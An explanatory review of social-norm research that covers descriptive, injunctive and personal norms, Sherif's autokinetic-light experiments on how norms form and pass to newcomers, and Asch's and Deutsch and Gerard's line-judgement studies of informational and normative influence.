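# Descriptive and Injunctive Social Norms: Psychological Theories, Evidence and Use in Artificial Agents

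## Three meanings of "norm"

A social norm is a standard of behaviour shared by a group, such as joining the back of the queue, dressing soberly for a funeral or not reading other people's letters. Unlike laws, norms are rarely written down. People learn them by watching and talking to one another, and enforce them with smiles and frowns more often than with fines. Social psychologists have run experiments on norms since the 1930s. Economists, philosophers and public-health researchers have since begun studying them, as have computer scientists who want artificial agents to fit in with human customs.

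Researchers use the word "norm" for several things. Suppose a student says that drinking is the norm at her university. She may mean that most students drink, or that students approve of drinking and disapprove of those who don't. Her friend may agree that both are true and still refuse to drink because he feels it would be wrong for him. Chung and Rimal (2016), in *Social Norms*, searched the literature of several disciplines and found that authors define and measure the key terms inconsistently. Rimal and Real (2003) had already complained about the number of labels in use, including "subjective norms", "normative influences" and "perceived prevalence".

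Partly because of this confusion, a number of social scientists in the 1980s saw little value in norms as an explanation of behaviour. They found the idea vague, hard to test and often contradictory. For example, people are expected to help those in need but also to mind their own business, so a researcher could cite a norm to explain whichever they did. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, replied that norms affect behaviour a good deal, but that researchers will only see the effect if they separate two kinds of norm that sometimes conflict.

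A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do in a given situation. An *injunctive norm* is what most of them approve or disapprove of in that situation. Cialdini and colleagues call these the "is" and "ought" meanings of "norm". The labels are useful but a little misleading, because an injunctive norm is also a fact about a group, whose members may approve of cruel acts or condemn harmless ones.

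A *personal norm* is what a person feels morally obliged to do, whatever others do or approve of. In *Normative influences on altruism*, Schwartz (1977) argued that people help others partly because they feel bound to act on their own norms. A personal norm can also forbid an action. In the experiment reported in *Effects of Negative Personal Norms on Helping-behavior* (1982), women who felt obliged to avoid an action helped less after an appeal than women with no personal norm about it.

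Many personal norms presumably begin as other people's norms. In the textbook chapter *Social Norms*, Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues describe an internalised norm as a social expectation that a person has taken into her own beliefs and values, so that it works without outside pressure. But a personal norm need not match any norm the surrounding group now holds. A vegetarian in a town of cattle farmers has a personal norm against eating meat, even though most people in the town eat it (the descriptive norm) and approve of eating it (the injunctive norm).

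Researchers can measure the personal norm separately, and it seems to have its own effect on behaviour. *Personal Norms and the Mediation of Legitimacy Effects on Helping* surveyed 316 housewives about welfare, with separate questions on their attitudes, the social norms they perceived and their own sense of obligation. Ten to twelve weeks later, callers telephoned each woman and asked her to volunteer for a campaign to raise welfare payments, varying how legitimate the recipients' need appeared. Legitimacy made a difference only to the women who did not feel a strong obligation towards welfare recipients, apparently because the others had already made up their minds.

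### Actual and perceived norms

A *perceived norm* is a person's belief about a descriptive or an injunctive norm, and it may be wrong. For example, a student at a large university meets a small share of her fellow students, remembers the noisy ones, and forms a belief about how much "everyone" drinks. The actual norm is a property of the group, but each member can perceive it differently.

Lapinski and Rimal (2005), in *An Explication of Social Norms*, made this distinction explicit for communication research, where the actual norm is called the "collective norm". Researchers still use the terms differently. Chung and Rimal use "descriptive norm" for how common people believe a behaviour is, whereas Cialdini and colleagues define it as what most others do. Two research teams can therefore both report a "descriptive norm" when one counted litter on the ground and the other asked people to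 guess how common littering is.

The difference matters because people's perceptions of a norm seldom match the actual rate of behaviour around them, according to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016). People form these perceptions from the behaviour of particular individuals, summary information about the group and signals from institutions. Prentice and Paluck (2020) compare a perceived norm to a hypothesis that a person keeps testing and revising. For example, a hotel guest who wonders whether people reuse their towels looks at what her roommate does and at the pile on the housekeeping cart.

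Student drinking is the best-known example of people misjudging a norm. *Misperceiving the college drinking norm and related problems* drew on surveys of 76,145 students at 130 American colleges and universities between 2000 and 2003. A large percentage of students overestimated how much their peers drank, whatever the actual norm on their campus. Students' beliefs about the campus norm also predicted their own drinking better than demographic characteristics did. This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction, since heavy drinkers may spend time with other heavy drinkers or assume that others drink as they do.

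People also misjudge what others approve of. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. The perceived injunctive norm can then sustain a practice even after the actual one has disappeared. Personal norms don't raise this problem because they are a person's own feelings of obligation, though people may misreport those feelings to researchers.

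### Where doing and approving part

People usually approve of common behavior, so the two social kinds of norm, descriptive and injunctive, are easy to confuse. But a behavior can be common even though most people disapprove of it, or rare even though most people approve of it.

| | Most people approve | Most people disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Queueing | Speeding well over the limit |
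| **Rare** | Donating bone marrow to a stranger | Theft |

For queueing and theft, the descriptive and injunctive norms favor the same behavior, so an observer cannot tell which of them a person is following. The two norms diverge for bone marrow donation. Nearly everyone admires donors but very few people donate, so a person who volunteers is not copying the majority. In *Elicitation of moral obligation and self-sacrificing behavior*, Schwartz presented appeals for marrow donors to 144 adults to study what makes people feel a moral obligation strongly enough to make a sacrifice.

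The AAA Foundation (2026), an American road-safety organisation, reports on a survey of 2,699 drivers in the summer of 2025. 83% believed that people important to them would disapprove of driving 15 miles per hour over the limit on a freeway, but about half had done it in the previous 30 days. 91% said that other drivers in their neighbourhood went too fast on freeways. By drivers' own accounts, speeding is common but not clearly a descriptive norm, because only about half do it. Drink-driving belongs in the same cell as theft, since 97% expected disapproval for driving over the legal alcohol limit and only 7% reported having driven after drinking in the past month.

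Whether drivers accept speeding depends a great deal on how far over the limit it is. In focus groups for the AAA Foundation's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), many drivers regarded about 10 miles per hour over as acceptable, and they often saw drivers who went slower than the surrounding traffic as the problem. According to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details 'Growing Acceptance' of Speeding*, three in ten drivers in the accompanying national survey agreed that "no one actually drives the speed limit". Mild speeding on a freeway is therefore closer to queueing than to theft. This is not true on a residential street, where 90% of the drivers in the 2025 survey expected disapproval for going 10 over. Norms apply to particular acts in particular situations, and "speeding" covers too many of them to have a single norm.

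The 2025 survey also measures several kinds of norm. The drivers' reports of their own speed, taken together, give an estimate of the actual descriptive norm, though probably one that is too low, because people underreport what looks bad. Their impressions of the neighbourhood are perceived descriptive norms. The 83% is a narrow kind of perceived injunctive norm that psychologists call a *subjective norm*, which is what a person thinks the people important to her want, rather than what people in general approve of. Measuring the actual injunctive norm would require asking each driver what she herself disapproves of and adding up the answers. The survey's closest question is about danger, and only 48% called driving 15 over on a freeway very or extremely dangerous. Drivers may be overestimating how much their friends and relations disapprove, but thinking something is dangerous is different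 from disapproving of it, and another third of the drivers called that speed moderately dangerous.

The table leaves out behaviour that people don't much care about. Chung and Rimal give the example of someone who believes that most people recycle but feels little pressure to do so, because the neighbours won't easily find out. The perceived descriptive norm is strong in this case, and the injunctive norm is weak. Many ordinary consumer choices follow the same pattern.

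### Why people follow each kind

Cialdini and colleagues assign a different motive to each kind of social norm. A descriptive norm motivates people because what most others do is evidence of what is likely to work. In their words, "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Copying the majority also saves a person the effort of thinking the matter through, and usually leads to a good choice. The acts can be trivial. In earlier experiments that Cialdini and colleagues cite, people picked a product because others had picked it, or looked up at the sky because others were looking up.

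An injunctive norm motivates people through the prospect of social *sanctions*, the rewards and penalties that others give for keeping or breaking a norm, including simple approval and disapproval. Personal norms work through a third motive, the pride or guilt that people expect to feel when they judge themselves by their own standards. In their focus theory, Cialdini and colleagues add that a norm influences people mainly when it has their attention at the moment they act.

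If the motives differ, changes in a person's condition should affect the two kinds of norm differently. McDonald and Crandall (2015) describe experiments in which exhausted people conformed less to information about what others approve of and more to information about what others do. People also felt more conflicted about conforming to injunctive norms than to descriptive ones. This is roughly what one would expect if copying others is a shortcut and heeding their disapproval takes effort.

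However, the pairing of norm and motive is a hypothesis about people, and the definitions don't guarantee it. A driver may match the speed of the traffic because she dislikes being honked at, or because she thinks it is the safe speed. In the 2026 survey, 49% of drivers agreed that going with the flow was safer for them than obeying the limit.

### Informational and normative influence

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguished two motives for going along with other people. *Informational influence* is following others because one takes their behaviour or opinion as evidence of what is true or sensible. *Normative influence* is following others to win their approval or avoid their disapproval. In an example from OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*, a traveller who follows the crowd off the plane because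 she thinks it will lead her to the baggage carousel is under informational influence. A teenager who starts smoking to belong to a group is under normative influence.

Deutsch and Gerard thought that normative and informational influence usually occur together, but they gave reasons for distinguishing them. A person can say things she doesn't believe because the people around her believe them. She can also accept an opponent's view as good evidence without wanting to agree with him.

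The distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms is about whether a norm concerns what people do or what they approve of. Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational and normative influence is about why somebody goes along. Either kind of norm can lead to either kind of influence, so "normative influence" does not mean the effect of an injunctive norm. Cialdini and colleagues come close to equating informational influence with the effect of descriptive norms, and normative influence with the effect of injunctive norms, when they cite Deutsch and Gerard in support of their two motives.

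A new employee who notices that everyone in the office stays until seven has learned only a descriptive norm. She may stay because she infers that the job takes that long, which is informational influence. Or she may stay because she fears her colleagues will think she is lazy, which is normative influence, even though nobody has expressed a view. If her colleagues disapprove of phoning a certain client, she may avoid calling him to keep their good opinion. She may equally avoid it because she infers that they have had trouble with him, in which case she is treating an injunctive norm as information.

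Researchers have used these terms carelessly. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave plainly wrong answers about the length of lines to match a unanimous group. Chung and Rimal attribute the results to "injunctive norms", but the participants observed other people's answers, which are behaviour, and later in the same review Chung and Rimal say that both kinds of norm were at work. Cialdini and colleagues use "normative influence" for the effects of both descriptive and injunctive norms. Deutsch and Gerard count a person's expectations of herself as a source of normative influence, and failing those expectations brings anxiety or guilt, so their term includes something very like a personal norm.

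### Ways of measuring norms

In laboratory groups, such as those in which Muzafer Sherif watched a norm form in 1935, and in field trials in streets, hotels or homes, researchers can change what people see others do or approve of and record how they then behave, so these methods can show cause and effect. Questionnaires and large surveys measure perceived and personal norms, and behaviour as far as people report it honestly, but by themselves they mostly yield correlations. Games for money measure what people will give up to follow a norm and what they expect of one another; the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms through such expectations. Judgement tasks measure whether people call an act right or wrong. With artificial agents, researchers can build in a rule or a learning process and measure the resulting behaviour, though its causes may differ from those of similar behaviour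 in people.

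## Sherif's laboratory groups and the forming of a norm

A stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to drift, even to people who know it is still. Psychologists call this the *autokinetic effect*. It happens because the viewer can see nothing else to judge the light's position against, and it disappears when several other objects become visible. Astronomers first reported it after watching stars.

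Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish psychologist, used the illusion to watch norms form in small groups, and described the results in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935). According to Sherif (1961), in *Conformity-deviation, norms, and group relations*, he wanted to know how new standards of conduct arise in a crisis, when the established ones break down. Three decades after the 1935 study, he explained in *Theoretical analysis of the individual-group relationship in a social situation* that he had not been studying eyesight. To study how standards form, he needed a task with no right answer. People who compare two sticks may agree because they can all see which is longer. The light does not move, so if a group comes to agree that it moves four inches, their agreement can't come from seeing how far it moved.

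### Men alone and men in groups

In the first experiment, each of 19 male students sat alone in a dark room, five metres from a light that shone through a hole one millimetre wide. A screen hid the apparatus until the room was dark, so he could not judge how far away it was. Sherif told each student that the light would start to move and asked him to press a key when it did. Two seconds after he pressed the key, the light went out, and he said how many inches it had moved. He made 100 of these judgements in a session. Sherif avoided students who had majored in psychology, since they might have known that the movement was an illusion.

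Each man settled into a range of his own, and his judgements clustered around a middle value. The men's medians ran from 0.36 to 9.62 inches. When Sherif asked how they had judged, some said they had compared each movement with the one before, and one said he had used his first estimate as a standard. Four men who did three sessions within a week stayed roughly within their original ranges.

Sherif then tested 40 men in eight groups of two and eight groups of three. They sat side by side in the dark and called out their estimates in any order they liked. In half of the groups, each man had one session alone before three sessions together, while the other groups had their three sessions together first. The table gives the gap, in inches, between the median estimates of two members in four of the groups.

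| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three men who began alone | 6.84 (alone) | 1.89 | 1.67 | 0.08 |
| Two men who began alone | 6.81 (alone) | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Two men who began together | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.63 (alone) |
| Three men who began together | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.56 (alone) |

Men who began alone often brought very different norms to the group and then moved towards one another, though not always steadily. In one pair the gap dropped from 2.01 inches to 0.02 in the first session together, then widened to about three-quarters of an inch. Groups that began together mostly agreed from the first session. When their members later judged the light's movement alone, each man's median was less than an inch from his median in the last group session.

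Sherif concluded that a group has more influence on people who first face a situation with the group than on people who have already made sense of it alone. However, the men who began alone never went back to judging alone, so he could not tell whether they would have kept the group's norm or returned to their own.

The group norms were not simply averages of what the members saw alone, and a member's standing could influence them considerably. In one group of three, the other two members followed one man's judgements in the first session. He was president of his college fraternity and manager of the football team. Sherif described the experiments again in his book *The Psychology of Social Norms* (1936) and used them as the basis for a general account of how customs, fashions and standards arise.

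### Whether the men saw what they reported

A subject might say the light moved four inches, to avoid seeming odd, while still seeing it move ten. Deutsch and Gerard would call this normative influence. Only about a quarter of Sherif's subjects said that the others had influenced them, but people may not notice such influence or may not want to admit it. A better test is whether the effect persists when the others are gone. Hood and Sherif (1962), in *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus*, credit this test to the psychologist Leon Festinger. They note that later experimenters found people keeping to judgements formed with others after 28 days, and even after a year.

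In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), Sherif paired each of seven subjects with a partner who was secretly working for him. The partner's judgements stayed within an inch of an assigned distance, which was two inches for the first pair and eight for the last. Each subject later judged alone. For six of the seven, more judgements fell within the partner's range in this second session than when the partner was present. The largest increase was in the last pair, from 17 of 50 judgements to 40.

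If the subjects had been trying to please the partner, one would expect the opposite. Sherif suggested that people dislike appearing easily led, and one subject wrote that resentment of the partner's monotonous answers had pushed their estimates apart. Practice may also simply have made the subjects' estimates steadier, as it does when people judge alone.

Hood and Sherif went further by having the other person leave before the participant began judging. Each of 24 male students waited in the dark while a planted "observer" finished what was supposedly a test of vision in low light. Half of the students overheard 18 estimates of one to five inches, and the other half overheard estimates of six to ten. The students' own median judgement was 3.98 inches in the first group and 6.79 in the second.

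On a questionnaire afterwards, the students gave much the same figures for how far the light had usually seemed to move. Hood and Sherif took this as evidence that the students had reported what they saw.

The questionnaire is a weak check, because a student who has just said "seven inches" dozens of times will probably write that down too. The observer's absence is better evidence, because the students had no reason to please him once he had gone, although the experimenter was still listening.

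The students' estimates drifted towards the observer's, even though 22 of the 24 thought that he had overestimated or underestimated the distances. This makes the drift harder to attribute to informational influence, which would otherwise be the obvious explanation. Perhaps the overheard numbers gave the students an idea of what a plausible distance was, and they adjusted from there.

### Passing a norm to newcomers

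People usually learn norms from groups that existed before they joined. Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture*, reproduced this in the autokinetic experiment. They planted confederates who reported movements of 15 to 16 inches, whereas people without confederates reported about 4. They then replaced the confederates one at a time with new subjects, and later replaced those subjects too, so that each "generation" learned from the one before.

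Jacobs and Campbell thought a norm established by confederates under the strongest conditions might last indefinitely. Their largest groups had three confederates and one newcomer. The inflated estimates persisted for several generations after the last confederate left, but they fell sharply towards the natural level, and the number of confederates made little clear difference. The estimates fell because each newcomer judged a little lower than the people he had learned from, and these small reductions accumulated.

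MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the planted norm had been too implausible to last. They compared three kinds of four-person group. In the first, newcomers formed a norm without interference, and later generations kept it at roughly 4 to 6 inches. In the second, three confederates gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches, centred on 12. In the third, the confederates' estimates were 15 to 21 inches, centred on 18. One member left after each round of judgements, and eight generations followed after the last confederate left. The table gives the median judgement, in inches, and the share of judgements inside the planted range.

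| Generation without confederates | 12-inch norm: median | In range | 18-inch norm: median | In range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 | 91% | 16.5 | 63% |
| Second | 10.5 | 83% | 12.5 | 28% |
| Fourth | 9.5 | 72% | 7.7 | 5% |
| Sixth | 8.2 | 37% | 6.5 | 1% |
| Eighth | 7.5 | 27% | 6.0 | 2% |

MacNeil and Sherif call a norm more arbitrary the further it departs from what people would settle on by themselves under the present conditions. The more arbitrary norm decayed faster, probably because the dark room still limits what people can believe they see. The light's brightness, its distance and how long it stays on all affect how far it seems to move. Sherif describes a 1958 experiment by Whittaker in which a partner gave estimates larger than any the subject had made alone. Estimates slightly above the subject's maximum pulled his judgements upwards. Those twice as large had less effect,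 and those eight or twelve times as large had no significant effect. Similarly, a newcomer to a group with an 18-inch norm hears estimates that hardly fit what he sees, so he gives a much lower one, and the next newcomer hears the lower numbers.

By the fourth generation, the 18-inch groups had dropped below the 12-inch groups. They would have stayed above them if every generation had moved the same fraction of the way back to the natural norm. This suggests that people partly disregard a norm they don't find credible, though with only two groups in each condition, the result could be chance.

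The two papers differ over how long an arbitrary norm should persist. Jacobs and Campbell's account of small, accumulating reductions seems to imply that any norm that departs from the natural one will eventually disappear. MacNeil and Sherif find this plausible for the dark room but point out that arbitrary norms elsewhere can last for centuries, as with the English spelling conventions that Norman-French scribes introduced. MacNeil and Sherif attribute the rapid collapse in the earlier experiment partly to the narrowness of the planted norm. The confederates' judgements stayed within one inch, whereas natural judgements spread over about seven.

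This explanation may be right, but MacNeil and Sherif did not test it. Both of their planted norms were seven inches wide and differed only in their centre. Their subjects also sat 16 feet from the light instead of 8, which leaves more room for apparent movement. By the eighth generation, the medians of their three kinds of group no longer differed significantly. Their results are better evidence of slower decay in moderate norms than of lasting norms.

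Weick and Gilfillan (1971), in *Fate of arbitrary traditions in a laboratory microculture*, found an arbitrary norm that lasted. Teams of three had to choose numbers that added up to a target, without communicating. The experimenters assigned each team one of at least 25 procedures. Teams with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Teams with an easy procedure kept it for all 11 generations, although other procedures were just as easy. The experimenters taught the procedure to each newcomer, which must have helped it survive. Even so, the result suggests that people abandon an arbitrary norm when the alternatives suit the situation better, but can keep it when the alternatives are only equally good, as with driving on the left rather than the right.

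### What subjects expected of the task

Alexander, Zucker and Brody (1970), in *Experimental Expectations and Autokinetic Experiences*, objected that the convergence depends on what subjects expect of the task. Subjects who believe that the light really moves, and that the experimenter is checking their accuracy, have a reason to give steady answers and to worry when their neighbours' answers differ. Without that belief, they have little more reason to agree than people comparing dreams. Pollis, Montgomery and Smith (1975) replied in *Autokinetic Paradigms*.

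Sherif's own procedure partly supports the objection. He told his subjects that the light would move and asked them to be as accurate as possible. He stopped asking groups which way it had moved, because conflicting answers might have exposed the illusion. In a separate experiment he told 20 students in Ankara that the light would move to the right, or to the left, and they reported 837 of 1,000 movements in the direction he had named. Hood and Sherif hid their interest in social influence, but their experiment does not remove the difficulty, because their students still believed that the light was moving.

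This would be a serious problem for the claim that people converge in any unclear situation. But the expectation is part of the explanation if the claim is that people use one another's estimates as evidence, because one person's estimate is evidence for another only if both think they are measuring the same thing. Sherif led his subjects to think this, whereas people trying to work out whether a noise in the night is dangerous already assume it.

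Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, ran the autokinetic experiment at three levels of institutionalisation. She defined a highly institutionalised act as one that other people could repeat without changing its meaning, and that people treat as part of external reality. At the lowest level, a subject simply worked with another person, and at the highest, the other person held a named office in an organisation. The more institutional the setting, the more faithfully subjects passed the judgements on, the longer they kept them and the more they resisted changing them. A norm's survival therefore depends on who appears to back it as well as on how well it fits what people see.

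### Whether the laboratory norm is an "ought"

Sherif used "norm" to mean the median of a set of judgements, which for a group is a descriptive norm. He also used it for the median of a man judging alone, who had no group to approve or disapprove of him. He did not ask his subjects what the others ought to say, and he gave them no way to reward or punish one another apart from any remarks they might make in the dark room.

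The subjects presumably felt that they ought to be accurate, but that obligation came from the experimenter's instructions and would have required them to abandon the group's figure if they had found a better one. In 1937 Sherif called the norm "fragile and, in a sense, artificial", and said that he was demonstrating a general psychological tendency rather than the way norms form in real life. His experiments explain how a group can come to share a standard, but not why its members would come to disapprove of someone who departs from it.

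The planted norms may also have faded partly because nobody showed approval or disapproval, or corrected newcomers who saw the light move less than 18 inches. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) uses a model of cultural change to study why arbitrary traditions persist. Earlier work had found that copying the majority cannot by itself stabilise a tradition that varies by degree, as an estimate of distance does. Groups can also reinforce a norm, as teachers do when they correct children's spelling. In the model, groups that did this kept their norms, and each group converged on its own tradition.

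Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, tested whether an "ought" can appear as information passes from person to person. They told participants about an imaginary island where, for example, purple berries poison creatures called Glerks. Each participant wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and each participant in the next generation learned about the island only from one of these messages. Over four generations, participants increasingly left out the reason and kept the instruction, so "Don't eat the purple berries because they are poisonous" became "Don't eat the purple berries".

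Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether the act was forbidden and whether Glerks were punished for it. Across five such dangers, the average for "forbidden" was 3.48 among people who only read the original text and 4.32 in the fourth generation. The average for "punished" rose from 3.21 to 3.82. These are modest shifts around the midpoint of 3.5, and the participants were describing rules for imaginary creatures rather than obeying or enforcing them. They were also passing on instructions such as "don't eat the berries", which are much easier to take as rules than the estimates Sherif's subjects passed on, such as "four inches".

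## Asch's line judgements and two reasons for conforming

Sherif's subjects had little information besides one another's estimates. The American psychologist Solomon Asch instead wanted to know what people do when they can see the right answer for themselves but everyone around them gives a wrong one. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) doubted the common view that people accept whatever a group tells them, and thought earlier researchers had neglected how often people resist.

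Each subject was a male student who joined seven to nine other students for what he thought was a test of visual judgement. The experimenter showed them a card with one line and a card with three, and asked everyone in turn to say aloud which of the three matched the single line. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the "critical" trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer because Asch had told them to. The line they chose was too long or too short by between three-quarters of an inch and an inch and three-quarters. The subject sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

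The majority put no other pressure on the subject. Asch told them not to argue, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers. In earlier versions the majority had been somewhat more active, which had made no difference as far as Asch could judge.

Of 37 students who judged the lines without hearing anyone else, 35 made no mistakes on the critical comparisons, and the group's error rate was 0.7%. Among the 123 students who faced a majority, the error rate was 36.8%. Individual results varied widely around a median of three conforming answers out of 12. Twenty-nine students, nearly a quarter, never went along with the majority, and slightly more than a quarter did so at least eight times.

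Subjects decided early whether to conform. More than half of those who ever gave in had done so by the second critical trial, and few who held out at the start gave in later. When Asch tripled the number of critical trials for another 19 subjects, the error rate was 37.6% and hardly changed over the session.

Subjects also conformed less when the majority's error was larger. In a variation with 18 subjects, errors fell from 56.7% when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch to 25.7% when they differed by three-quarters. But Asch (1955) reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that some people gave in even when the difference was seven inches. Some of them probably did not think the majority was right.

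### What the subjects said, and what they wrote

Asch interviewed each subject immediately afterwards, and in *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments* (1952) he called these interviews an indispensable source of evidence. Some subjects had gone along because they believed the others. One who made eight errors said he knew "the group can't be wrong". Others mainly wanted to avoid standing out, and a man who made ten errors said it was "more pleasant to agree than to disagree". Many feared that dissent would expose some defect in their eyesight or their mind. One man, who gave in only once, feared the others would pity him rather than disapprove of him.

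Some subjects came to believe that the majority was right but still called out what they saw, because they felt obliged to report it honestly. They seem to have followed a personal norm over both the group's example and their own best guess about the facts.

The interviews are imperfect evidence about motives, because subjects who had yielded underestimated how often they had done so, and Asch found many of the answers guarded. Changing the situation to see whether people still conform is more informative. In one variation, 14 subjects heard the majority answer aloud but wrote down their own answers, on the pretext that they had arrived too late to join the spoken part. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual figure.

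These subjects had the same evidence about the lines as the others, so the fall in errors suggests that much of the usual effect came from having to disagree in public. Subjects may have made the remaining errors because they believed the majority was right. But 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so some may still have worried about how they would look.

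### One dissenting ally

Asch also varied the number of people in the majority and whether they all agreed. A single opponent had little effect, and subjects made errors on 3.6% of critical trials. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6% and three raised it to 31.8%. Adding more opponents made little difference, and the error rate with a majority of 15 was 31.2%.

Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person gave correct answers, subjects made a quarter as many errors as against a unanimous majority. They generally felt warmly towards this partner, but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

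The partner might have helped because he was right or simply because he disagreed with the others. To find out which, Asch planted a dissenter who was also wrong. When the dissenter chose a line closer to the correct one than the majority's choice, the majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. When he chose a line further from the correct one than the majority's choice, errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner, although he gave the subject no support for the correct answer.

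This looks like good evidence for normative influence, since a subject who is not the only dissenter has less reason to feel conspicuous. But informational influence could also explain it. Unanimity is persuasive partly because several people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Somebody who makes a wild error shows that people in the room can misjudge the lines, which might make the majority's answer less convincing.

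Asch then tested what happened when subjects lost their partner. During the first six trials, when the partner answered truthfully, 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, they began making errors about as often as subjects who had never had one. When he instead left for a supposed appointment with the dean, errors rose less. Both changes left the subject alone against the majority, but a partner who changes sides also appears to withdraw his earlier support for the correct answers.

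### Deutsch and Gerard's conditions

Deutsch and Gerard designed their experiment to show that normative influence operates alongside informational influence. They tested 101 New York University students, using three other judges instead of Asch's larger majority. Each student made two series of 18 comparisons, one with the lines in view and one from memory, about three seconds after the lines disappeared. As in Asch's experiment, the other judges gave wrong answers on 12 comparisons in each series.

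The table gives the mean number of wrong answers in the majority's direction.

| Condition | Lines in view (of 12) | From memory (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an erasable pad | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an unsigned sheet | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
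| Anonymous, own answer first on a signed sheet | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| Face to face, own answer first on an unsigned sheet | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Face to face, own answer first on a signed sheet | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.52 |

In the anonymous conditions, partitions separated the students, who answered by pressing buttons. Lights on each student's panel supposedly showed what the others had chosen, but an accomplice controlled the lights. The students therefore received the same information as in the face-to-face condition, but nobody watched them answer. They made fewer errors than the face-to-face group, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed the difference to normative influence.

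The difference is about one answer in 24, much smaller than the drop Asch found with written answers. Deutsch and Gerard think the difference would have been larger if they had explained the anonymity better, because many students did not realise that nobody could identify their answers. Three strangers may also have been less intimidating to begin with than Asch's larger groups, which sometimes included the subject's friends.

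Students in the anonymous condition still made nearly six errors. Since Asch's subjects made almost none when judging alone, Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people also treat others' answers as evidence. They compare those answers to a measuring instrument that contradicts a person's own eyes. The person might trust the instrument even though it cannot approve or disapprove of them. The conclusion is plausible, but Deutsch and Gerard did not test a group judging alone, and Asch's comparison group did not judge lines from memory. Some of the remaining errors may also have come from students who thought the others could identify them.

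The group prize had the largest effect. The experimenters promised Broadway tickets to each member of the five groups, out of 20, with the fewest total errors. Copying a wrong answer therefore hurt the whole group's chances, yet students made more than twice as many errors as in the ordinary anonymous condition. Seven of the 15 students spontaneously mentioned feeling obliged to the other members, and nobody in the condition without a prize did.

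Deutsch and Gerard interpret this as normative influence. To the objection that people might trust fellow group members' judgement more, they replied that the others were strangers in both conditions and appeared equally willing and able to judge correctly. This does not fully answer the objection, because a prize for accuracy gives people reason to think the others are trying harder. But greater trust would not explain why so many students spoke of obligation.

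In the commitment conditions, students wrote down an answer before learning what the others had chosen. Deutsch and Gerard wanted to see whether pressure to stick to one's own judgement could counteract pressure from the group. Some students signed their sheets and handed them in, while others threw away unsigned ones. Both procedures nearly eliminated conformity. Conformity fell less when students wrote on a toy pad and wiped it clean after each answer. Deutsch and Gerard inferred that people feel some pressure to be true to themselves, and more when others might find out what they first wrote. They suspected that students with unsigned sheets had still felt publicly committed to their answers.

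That suspicion does not explain why, face to face, students made more errors with signed sheets than with unsigned ones. Writing down an answer may also make it harder for people to persuade themselves that they had agreed with the others all along. Deutsch and Gerard accept that the pad had this effect. If so, some of the reduction in errors came from students having a clearer record of what they had seen.

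Uncertainty increased errors across the experiment, with students averaging 2.20 when the lines were in view and 2.60 when they judged from memory. This difference doesn't separate the two motives, because people who are unsure have more reason to rely on others and less reason to insist on their own view. Students who began with the memory series also made more errors in total than those who began with the lines in view (5.71 compared with 4.12), apparently because those who gave in early found it easier to do so again.

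Together, these comparisons suggest that people conform for two reasons. People conformed more when they answered in front of others or shared a prize with the group, which is hard to explain if they used the others' answers only as information. But people also conformed when they thought nobody could identify them, which fear of the others' reactions does not easily explain. The experiment gives no reliable estimate of how much each motive contributes.

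### Where the motives and the norms come apart

Asch's subjects faced a descriptive norm, at least within the room, because everyone else there chose the same line. Cialdini and colleagues pair descriptive norms with informational influence, and this pairing fits well for the subjects who decided that the others must be right.

It fails for the subjects who went along because they feared disapproval. Nobody had said that they ought to agree, and the only explicit instruction, the experimenter's request for accuracy, favoured disagreeing. Asch also emphasised that the group applied no sanctions. These subjects apparently inferred from what everyone else did that the group would disapprove of anyone who did otherwise, so they followed a descriptive norm because they imagined an injunctive one.

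The students competing for theatre tickets were in a similar position. The experimenters rewarded correct answers, but the students still felt obliged to agree with the group. Researchers who tell people what others do therefore need something like an anonymous condition to find out which motive people are acting on.

Neither experiment tested the opposite case, in which people learn what others approve of without seeing what they do, so the experiments can't show how often people treat approval as information.

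### How the effect has held up

Asch tested only white male American students in the 1950s, so his error rate might reflect that place and time. Psychologists have since repeated the experiment many times. FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching text from an organisation that promotes reproducible research, treats Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis as one of the main tests of how well the effect has lasted. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* reports that replications show some decline in North America after the 1950s and some variation across cultures, but considerable conformity everywhere.

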